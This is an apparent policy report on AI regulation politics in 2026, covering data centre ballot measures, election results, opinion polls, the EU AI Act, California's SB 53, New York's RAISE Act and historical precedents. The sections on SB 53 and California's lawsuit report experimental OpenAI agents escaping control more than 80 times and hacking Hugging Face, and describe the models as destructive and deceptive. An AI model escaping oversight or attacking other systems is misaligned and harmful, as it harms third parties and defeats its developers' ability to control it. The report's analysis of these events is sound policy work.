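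Data centres had the most visible effect. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, more than half of them in Ohio. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and others banned them entirely (Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Only one result, in Harwood, North Dakota, favoured the industry.

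Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. These places are also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organised. But a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of people across Ohio also favoured a temporary ban. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, credits years of work by Black environmental organisers, who campaigned on utility costs and pollution.

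Several winners of larger races had also attacked data centres. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat after calling his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat a senator whom she called "Data Center Darline", although Leading the Future's network had spent up to $4.8 million on the other side. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium. Abbott had already ordered a pause on new data centres, so that race is weak evidence on whether opposing them wins votes.

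In Texas the issue was also public money. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that one estimate puts at about $3.3 billion. A local organiser told Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*) that rural voters connected such tax breaks with the closure of their schools.

The results for candidates backed by AI groups suggest that party mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI. Public First supported candidates of both parties who favoured safeguards. The Democrats it supported won, and most of the Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won, and Public First backed the Republican.

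Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together reported that all 11 candidates they targeted lost. That total counts Husted twice because he was on both lists, so the groups targeted 10 people. Nine were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party. The national swing can explain their defeats, but not that of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles.

Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive general-election races, and its wins came mostly in safe seats. It follows the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% by backing favourites, although about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Such claims are meant to frighten legislators, so if a run of expensive defeats reduces that fear, the industry may be weakened more by this than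 by the loss of the seats.

Safety regulation gained most clearly from the election of particular candidates. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will succeed Pelosi in her San Francisco district. She had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after proposing a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. He presented AI to voters as a question of jobs and living costs. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local contests, but that the election result makes strong federal legislation much more likely.

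### What could split the alliance

Partisanship is the most immediate danger to these coalitions. Federal bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them, so federal AI regulation needs Republican support for at least the next two years. Public First's strategy depended on electing Republicans who would provide it, and most of them lost. If Republican voters become more confident in AI while Democrats lead the fight against it, Republican legislators may start to see safety rules as the other party's policy. The Republican attorneys general suing OpenAI are the best evidence that this has not happened yet.

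Construction jobs divide the labour movement. Data centres employ few people once they open, but building one provides work for electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, sometimes for years. The Iron Workers supported SB 1047, which would not have threatened their members' jobs, but they have far more to lose from a moratorium on new data centres. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect progressives to follow Senator Bernie Sanders in demanding moratoriums, while business-friendly Democrats prefer community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises money or jobs to the town. One Democratic insider told them that there was no plan and that factions were fighting one another.

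Safety advocates also disagree about whether to make advanced AI safer or stop building it. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between those who want developers to stop advancing and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. Anthropic's political funding makes the dispute harder to settle. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", yet campaign finance trackers put it in the same "pro-safety" category as Public First, whose largest known backer is the AI company Anthropic. The two groups can attack the same candidate, but they would be unlikely to agree on a law that let Anthropic continue as it is.

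Some coalition members already change sides from one issue to the next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, opposed the original proposal for chatbot age checks, and sided with OpenAI on copyright.

A compromise on preemption could divide the alliance. The December 2025 order proposed exempting state laws on children and data centres from preemption. If Congress passed a preemption law with those exemptions, parents' groups and local campaigners would have much less reason to oppose it than they had in 2025. Safety organisations would then have fewer allies in defending state laws on frontier models, unless those groups chose to defend these laws too.

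## What rules do these coalitions ask for and get?

The opponents of preemption needed to agree on very little. Writing a law is harder because its supporters have to decide which companies it covers and what those companies must do. Most polls don't help much with these decisions, since they measure whether people want regulation but not what kind.

### What the public wants from a law

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can work out which features attract them.

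Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation. Governments or technology companies would write it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. Software set these features at random, so if people chose proposals with a certain feature more often, the feature itself must be the reason.

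People's strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each.

The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three areas. People wanted governments rather than companies to write the rules for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace. Their preference for international rules was strongest in warfare. Britons, Germans and Americans favoured safety most, while in China the preference was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones.

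Before the experiment, respondents rated how much they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Neither left-right views nor trust in government predicted the answer. Support was higher among people who saw AI as risky and among those who knew more about it. These results help explain why many Americans can want regulation from a government they don't trust.

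The experiment shows which direction people want the rules to take but not how strict they want them to be. The proposals didn't mention any trade-offs, and "people's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from biased hiring software or from extinction.

A German study did find some influence of politics. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, commissioned by the German government in June 2023. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, including 94% of those intending to vote for left-wing parties and 88% of those intending to vote for right-wing ones.

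The team used a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows connect each survey answer to the answers it depends on. Software searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and kept the arrows that appeared often enough. The researchers could then fix one answer and see how the probabilities of the others changed. For example, if a person thinks the planned EU rules are too strict, the probability that they want any legal requirements falls from 90% to 73%.

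Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was by far the best predictor of whether people thought the EU rules were strict enough. Among those who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% found the rules too weak, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules before, so most were probably judging them by their feelings about AI rather than knowledge of the law. These results don't prove causation, partly because the researchers ruled out some directions of influence in advance.

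### Rules, a ban or nothing

The most specific recent American figures come from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Respondents chose between pairs of approaches to advanced AI:

| Choice | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Required safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66 | 21 | 13 |
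| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 20 |

The institute isn't neutral, since its work includes convincing policymakers and the public that action on AI is urgently needed, according to AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. It drew the sample from online panels that people choose to join, then weighted the answers to match the electorate.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The full questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describe the standards as guardrails that would stop people using AI to create bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, goals few people would oppose. The "no regulation" option mentions neither danger and says users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. It also omits possible advantages of not regulating, such as faster medical research or staying ahead of China.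 The report says the questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but this one contains no argument against the standards.

Support was lower when questions included critics' objections. In those questions, 59% supported government testing for national security risks, 65% a formal safety review and 71% mandatory tests before release. These are probably better estimates than 78%, and they are still majorities. A Fox News poll in May 2026, which reached most of its 1,002 registered voters by telephone, also found that voters ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

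Support for a ban depended mostly on the alternative offered. It fell from 63% to 21% when respondents could choose required standards instead. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from a data centre with no special AI rules to one with AI guardrails. Many people who tell pollsters they want a ban may therefore accept rules instead.

### Regulating uses and regulating models

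A law can regulate AI by use or by capability. A law on use sets duties for a task, such as hiring, whatever system performs it. A law on capability sets duties for the developer of a powerful model, whatever its customers do with it. Legislators usually identify powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them.

| Law | What it covers | Main requirements | Position in December 2026 |
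|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Listed practices, such as social scoring | Do not sell or use | In force since February 2025, with two additions from 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, some policing, safety parts of products | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Documentation for all, testing and incident reports for the largest | In force since August 2025 |
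| New York City's hiring law | Automated hiring tools | Yearly bias audit, notice to candidates | In force since 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ calculations | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ calculations | Published safety plans, incident reports, registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

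Chatbot laws such as California's SB 243 also regulate a use.

The EU AI Act combines both approaches. It sorts uses into tiers by risk and bans the top tier, which includes software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk uses are legal but require the most paperwork. In the tier below, people must be told that systems such as chatbots are AI. Most other software faces no special requirements.

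The EU has postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It delayed the rules by 16 months for hiring and similar uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). One reason was that European standards bodies had not written the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only that October, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

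In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas campaigners against AI hiring would complain that workers must wait longer for protection.

The same law added bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December. The Grok scandal had drawn attention to both problems earlier in the year. The bans may have come faster because the victims were so visible, though a ban is also simpler to introduce because it needs no technical standards.

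The EU kept its rules for general-purpose AI models on their original schedule. Developers of all such models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model passes the higher threshold, its developer must also test it, reduce any "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These rules took effect more than two years before the rules on AI hiring are due, although Germans strongly dislike AI hiring. Only a few companies build the largest models, while thousands make or use hiring software. The companies building the largest models can also follow a code of practice while they wait for standards.

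### California and New York

California passed SB 53 in 2025, after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law covers developers that train models above a set computing threshold. They must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

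California's AI safety law doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. According to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, legislators weakened the law by dropping safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, making it the most popular idea in the survey.

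The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, considered the narrower law a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had much to gain from showing that it took the break-in seriously, but its request gives legislators an opportunity to amend the law.

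New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must happen in one of the ways the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). Its rule on loss of control also requires death or injury, so another break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not be reportable in New York either.

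New York keeps the incident reports confidential. That may make companies more candid, but residents and journalists can't check whether officials act on the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that the state pass them to other states through a secure system that financial regulators already have.

Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the strictest duties, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. But New York seems to be preparing to enforce the law. Its oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September, when Governor Hochul said the state might also require a "kill switch" (Spangler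 (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

### How the public's distinctions enter the law

People judge AI largely by what it is for, and parts of the EU AI Act reflect similar distinctions. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, which would include much medical research, an area where Americans welcome AI. It treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts software that detects financial fraud, one of the uses Americans accept most readily. It places no special duties on weather forecasting. EU legislators weren't following American polls, but they were probably responding to the same concern about machines that decide what happens to people.

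Elsewhere, the law differs from public opinion. The Act exempts military AI, even though people in the seven countries studied by Lundgren and Tallberg wanted, on average, government and international rules for AI in warfare. It also treats many medical devices with AI as high-risk, including AI that reads scans, which patients would probably accept, because older product safety law already requires outside checks on them. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the main high-risk rules and into the machinery sector's own rules (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*), so manufacturers won't have to satisfy two overlapping laws.

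A broad definition of AI can include systems that nobody was angry about. The EU AI Act's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. That could include ordinary statistical software as well as chatbots. The Act's list of high-risk uses limits the effect, and it also exempts systems from the high-risk rules if they perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, unless they profile people.

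New York City's hiring law covers tools based on ordinary statistics, but only if they substantially assist or replace human judgment. An employer can therefore argue that the law doesn't apply because a recruiter makes the real decision. The federal ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 also had a broad definition, which covered automated systems that produce a score or recommendation, including many that most people wouldn't call AI.

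SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of these problems because they cover only general models trained on broad data with computing above a very high threshold. A scan reader or a fraud detector falls outside them. But the threshold measures how much computing went into a model, not how dangerous it is, so a developer who finds a way to reach the same abilities with less computing could fall below it.

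### What each grievance has produced

| Grievance | Remedy sought | Law or rule obtained | Does it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Consent, payment, disclosure | EU summaries of training data, state laws on voice and likeness | Yes, but only to disclose their sources and respect those rights |
| Jobs | Human review of dismissals, layoff reports, taxes on AI companies | EU directive on platform work, New York's layoff form | Only as employers |
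| Decisions about people | Human control, bias checks | EU high-risk rules (delayed), New York City's hiring audits | Only if they make or use such a system |
| Children and chatbots | Age limits, liability | California's SB 243 | Only if they run a chatbot |
| Sexual images | Bans | EU ban since 2 December | Yes, if their models can make them |
| Data centres | Pauses, separate electricity rates | New York's executive order, local moratoriums | Only through the buildings they need |
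| Catastrophic risk | Required tests, outside audits, a halt to development | SB 53, RAISE Act, EU duties for the largest models | Yes, because of what the models might do |

The grievances that mobilise the most people have mostly produced rules about employers, products and buildings. The much smaller group worried about catastrophe has won the rules that bind frontier developers most directly, though in a weaker form than it wanted. In New York, *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) was still urging Governor Hochul in October to sign bills on chatbots and data centres that the legislature had passed, while the state was preparing to enforce the RAISE Act, its law on frontier developers.

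Culpepper's account of business power may explain part of this. Data centres and chatbots are prominent issues, so companies and their allies fight those bills in public. SB 53 reached the governor with far less attention, which made it easier to pass but also easier for lobbyists to weaken.

### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general state laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and governments have long used it against pollution.

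Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its experimental models could be destructive and deceptive, but removed some of their safeguards for testing and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls. The company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 incidents publicly (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)).

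The complaint rejects talk of "rogue" AI and blames the company's decisions. In Sandman's terms, this gives outrage a target. It also makes a better legal case, because a court can order a company to change how it tests its models but can't do much about a machine's intentions.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It says it has published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Showing that the problem is common wouldn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

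The penalties could be small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. A judge who counted every misled customer could reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and stop the practices that caused them.

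Such an order could regulate the testing of unreleased models more directly than SB 53 does, but it would bind only OpenAI, and the case may take years. Bonta must also persuade the court to apply nuisance law to software experiments. California's courts have applied that law broadly before. In 2017, an appeals court upheld a ruling that made former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove the hazard from people's homes, decades after they had promoted the paint.

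## Does regulation driven by everyday grievances reduce catastrophic risk?

California's suit uses two old state laws, neither about AI, to challenge how OpenAI tests its unreleased models. Some campaigners hope that laws on chatbots, jobs and data centres will be similarly useful by giving governments powers they could later use against more dangerous systems. Critics of this stepping-stone argument reply that each law deals only with the grievance that produced it.

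### The stepping-stone argument

Trippenbach and colleagues expect the technology industry to win most contests over issues that voters rank low. They want campaigns about jobs and children to make AI matter more to voters, which would create "policy demand" for laws on catastrophic risks too. They cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy change since 1945. But those groups presumably won on the subjects they campaigned about, while this argument depends on campaigns about jobs and children leading to laws on catastrophic risks.

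Grievances could also leave governments better equipped to handle catastrophic risks. A regulator that handles complaints about chatbots needs staff who understand language models and the legal power to demand a company's internal documents. Both would be useful if a model started helping people to build weapons. In about a year, Iowa's attorney general went from dealing with chatbots that flirted with children to dealing with AI agents that hacked other companies.

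The public would need little persuading to support the wider rules. In August, Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), reported a poll in which 89% of the state's voters wanted required safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful models, while 66% supported a temporary halt to building AI data centres. Yet people fill council meetings over data centres. If campaigners could direct even a little of that energy to safety tests, legislators might find it easier to require them than to pass moratoriums.

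So far, though, the laws that bind frontier developers have passed without a mass movement behind them. California passed SB 53 with little public attention, in the same session as its chatbot law. Everyday grievances may still help to strengthen such laws or defend them against preemption.

### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

In Britain, one family's loss arguably led to powers over a whole industry, which makes it the best precedent for the stepping-stone argument. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017 after seeing a great deal of self-harm material on social media. Her father, Ian Russell, began speaking publicly about her death in January 2019 and became a leading campaigner. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death, and a year later Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. The Act covers terrorism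 and fraud as well as harm to children, and the government has since extended it to chatbots.

The dates do not fit that story well. The government published its first plans, the Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper, in October 2017, according to IICSA, the public inquiry into child sexual abuse. Molly died a few weeks later. Iptegrity's *OnlineSafetyBill* traces the idea back to 2014 and mentions a 2015 bill that Parliament did not adopt. By the time her father spoke out, the government had also announced a code of practice for social media companies and a requirement that they report publicly on how they handle harmful content.

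The Act's central idea was also ready early. In 2018 Lorna Woods and William Perrin, working with the charity Carnegie UK, sketched out a "duty of care", under which companies must take reasonable steps to protect their users. The government's White Paper of April 2019 proposed a version of it, as Carnegie UK Trust's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021) notes.

The plan covered more than children's safety from the start. The Green Paper included hate crime and cyberbullying, and the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019) added terrorism, disinformation and gang violence. Its foreword cites the mosque attacks in New Zealand a few weeks earlier. In the Commons debate on the day of publication, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), one MP invoked Molly Russell's family and the victims of those attacks in the same sentence. If anything, the plan later narrowed.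 In late 2022 ministers dropped the duties on legal but harmful material seen by adults and strengthened those that protect children.

Molly's death and her father's campaign probably did more to keep the Bill from being dropped than to start or widen it. Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023), in *It's (nearly) here*, count six years and eight secretaries of state between the Green Paper and the final vote. Smith (2023), in *The Pocket Online Safety Bill*, lists critics who said the Bill threatened free expression and privacy, among other faults, yet it had almost universal support across parties. Few MPs wanted to tell bereaved parents that they had voted against it. One provision was a direct response to those families and lets bereaved parents see their dead child's data.

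The Act requires companies to assess the risks that come from a service's design, which safety campaigners would want and which resembles what SB 53 requires of frontier developers. But the duties concern what users see and do on a service. The extension to chatbots followed another visible scandal, over Grok, and dealt with the kind of illegal content that caused it. Ofcom still has no power under the Act to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The British precedent is therefore much stronger evidence that grievances sustain regulators than that they lead regulators to address different dangers.

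### What the remedies leave alone

A model that can help someone design a pathogen can still do so after its developer has paid for its training data and added age checks. Some remedies do have useful side effects. A detailed enough public summary of training data could show outside experts whether a developer used research on dangerous viruses. Lawsuits over chatbots can force companies to hand over internal documents, which may reveal how they weigh safety against speed. But someone has to look for this information, and a plaintiff suing over a child's death has no reason to ask about bioweapons.

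Rules driven by everyday grievances could slightly increase catastrophic risk. Legislators who have passed a chatbot law may feel they have dealt with AI, and companies may move safety staff from testing models to complying with age rules. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

### Settling grievances one by one

A company that faces an angry coalition can try to satisfy its members separately. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported from an October poll for the news site Semafor that AI companies could weaken support for statewide data centre moratoriums by committing to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental impact.

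ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) is another poll that suggests how large the effect might be. This July survey of 2,202 registered American voters, conducted for an advocacy group that wants guardrails on AI, asked about a data centre that disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review. Of those surveyed, 58% would let the project go ahead and 24% would stop it. The question left out noise and lost farmland, so a real project would probably get less support. People who are already open to a data centre nearby may be less demanding. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that many of them are willing to pay something for it, as long as it costs them no more than Amazon Prime.

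Companies could also pay people. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed over 3,200 American adults in June 2026 and found that about 83% did not support a local data centre. When asked what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds, those people gave a median answer of $10,000. If half of them switched at that price, support would rise from about 17% to nearly 60%. The institute estimates that the rebates would cost $240 million in a median-sized county, about 12% of the average value of the projects that local campaigns stopped in early 2026. However, 22% of the non-supporters, or about 18% of all adults, would accept only payments above $1 million. People may also ask for a different sum when the offer is real.

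*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a survey, paid for by OpenAI, that suggests who would still oppose data centres if companies settled the everyday grievances. When it asked American voters in late October what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid, 13% water and 15% the harms of AI. If companies convincingly settled the first three, they would have dealt with the worries of 51% of voters. The opposition would be about half as large, and people worried about AI itself would make up 15 of the remaining 49 points, or about 31%, twice their original share. This is a rough guide, because most people in the Virginia survey considered five different factors when they judged a data centre, and answering one worry may not satisfy them.

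The same thing could happen across the whole alliance for regulating AI. The table imagines four settlements and who might be left after each.

| If companies ... | Who could stop campaigning | Who might carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Buy licences for training data | Publishers, record companies and authors who get paid | Artists who lose work to AI that copies nobody in particular |
| Add age checks and parental controls | Parents' groups concerned with companion chatbots | Attorneys general whose suits also cover self-improving AI |
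| Accept limits on AI in union contracts | Workers whom the contracts cover | Young people whom employers never hire |
| Pay for power and protect water supplies | Many residents near proposed sites | People who object to the noise, the land use or AI itself |

After all four settlements, safety organisations would still be campaigning, but without many of the allies who can fill a council chamber or call a strike. Anthropic's settlement with authors shows that a company can end a dispute by paying for pirated books, without accepting any limit on the models it trains.

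But settlements do not always end a group's involvement. Actors and musicians wrote in support of SB 1047 a week after they had won protection for their own voices and likenesses. A promise may also fail to settle a grievance if people do not believe it. In the Rainey Center's survey *Data Centers* (2026), 61% of American voters wanted Congress to turn the ratepayer pledge into law, and only 15% thought the voluntary version was enough.

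The opposition may also be harder to buy off than the polls on electricity suggest, because many opponents do not live near a data centre. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) found that only 8% of American opponents knew of one near their home. Developers can compensate people who live beside a site, but they have nothing obvious to offer opponents who live far away.

Dislike of AI also seems to play a larger part in opposition to data centres than Gallup's and Annenberg's polls implied. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports an August survey of 2,007 adults by the London pollster Public First (not the American political network of the same name). More Americans supported than opposed building data centres for online banking and video streaming (42% to 24%), but opinion on data centres for training AI was about even (31%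 to 33%). The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which researchers in Virginia compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. They concluded that people judge those other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre by their opinion of the whole AI industry.

*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reached a different conclusion in April. It found that people judge data centres much as they judge other industrial projects, and care more about the quality of local life than about power prices. Both findings may have been right at the time, since hostility to data centres grew so quickly over the summer. In either case, paying the electricity bill would leave much of the opposition in place.

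### Would fewer data centres slow frontier AI?

Moratoriums on data centres are the remedy for everyday grievances most likely to affect frontier AI directly, because developers need enormous computing power to train their models. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much existing or proposed moratoriums would slow these developers. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, argue that ageing power grids and delays in connecting to them threaten American data centres far more than local opposition does. Local campaigns stopped 20 projects in the first quarter of 2026, less than 1% of those in development.

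Moratoriums would have to remove a very large share of a developer's computing power to delay that developer by even a year. Suppose that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months. A developer that lost half of its planned computing power would then reach any given level of computing power six months late, and one that lost a tenth would be about four weeks late. If growth were only twofold a year, the delays would be twice as long.

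Developers would also try to protect their most important work. A company short of capacity could raise prices or slow its chatbot before it cancelled a training run, so customers might feel the shortage first.

Most of the proposed halts are temporary and cover a single state. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) describes bills that would have halted construction until March 2027 in Georgia, until November 2029 in Oklahoma and for one year in New Hampshire. Companies can build in another state or country in the meantime. Moving abroad could increase catastrophic risk if the host country scrutinized safety less, although American developers would still have to obey American law.

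A nationwide halt, by contrast, would close off the easiest alternatives. Even then, a delay would reduce the danger only if researchers or governments used the time well. The national bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is meant to ensure this by keeping the halt in place until Congress passes a law on the dangers of AI.

### European medicines and European food

Europeans once distinguished between kinds of biotechnology much as people now distinguish between kinds of AI. Surveys for the European Commission found majorities in favour of medical uses of genetic engineering, but only about a quarter of Europeans supported genetically modified (GM) food in 2005. A team led by George Gaskell analysed the Commission's 1996 survey in *Nature* and found that perceived risk did little to predict support. People would accept some risk if they thought a use was beneficial, but moral doubts acted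 almost as a veto. Americans' objections to AI-written dating profiles seem similar to these moral doubts.

European law followed the division. Medicines from GM bacteria, including most insulin, go through the approval system for medicines, where regulators test their quality, safety and effectiveness. GM crops need a special authorisation because of how they are made. European governments largely stopped approving new ones between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 each country has been able to ban the cultivation of GM crops that the EU has approved.

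These rules seem to have prevented little harm to health, since large scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Many opponents also wanted to protect small farms and wild plants, which is a separate question. Anger about food also does not seem to have led to tighter control of the most dangerous biotechnology, such as experiments that make viruses spread more easily.

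Safety campaigners might learn more from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, after scientists publicly disagreed about the safety of gene-splicing experiments, the city council halted the riskier ones for several months and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel recommended letting the work resume under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones. The city's 1977 ordinance also bound private companies, which the federal guidelines did not, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The dispute produced a safety rule because residents objected to the experiments themselves, whereas few people who oppose a data centre ask the council to inspect what the company trains there.

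### Reactors and warheads

Opponents of nuclear power in the United States strongly influenced whether and where companies could build reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators required evacuation plans. Suffolk County in New York refused to take part in one for the nearly finished Shoreham plant, which never entered commercial operation. A 1976 California law restricts new reactors until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state's reason was economic, while federal law reserved the regulation of radiation safety for federal officials. If Congress preempts state rules on AI models, states may likewise still be able to block a data centre over electricity bills but not over what the models inside might do.

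The campaigns against reactors had far less effect on nuclear weapons. Global arsenals grew throughout the largest protests against power plants and peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Treaties between Washington and Moscow, and then the end of the Cold War, brought them down. Trippenbach and colleagues credit an earlier movement, whose members remembered the Second World War, with winning international treaties and the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But governments had their own reasons for creating the agency, which grew out of an American plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

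An everyday grievance once helped to restrict nuclear testing, but it did not stop the arms race. In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and in children's teeth, and the alarm helped to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water. Fallout dropped sharply, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

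Regulation probably made nuclear reactors safer, but it also made them more expensive. Utilities that did not build reactors often burned coal, whose smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. A moratorium on data centres could cause similarly hidden harm if it delayed useful medical research.

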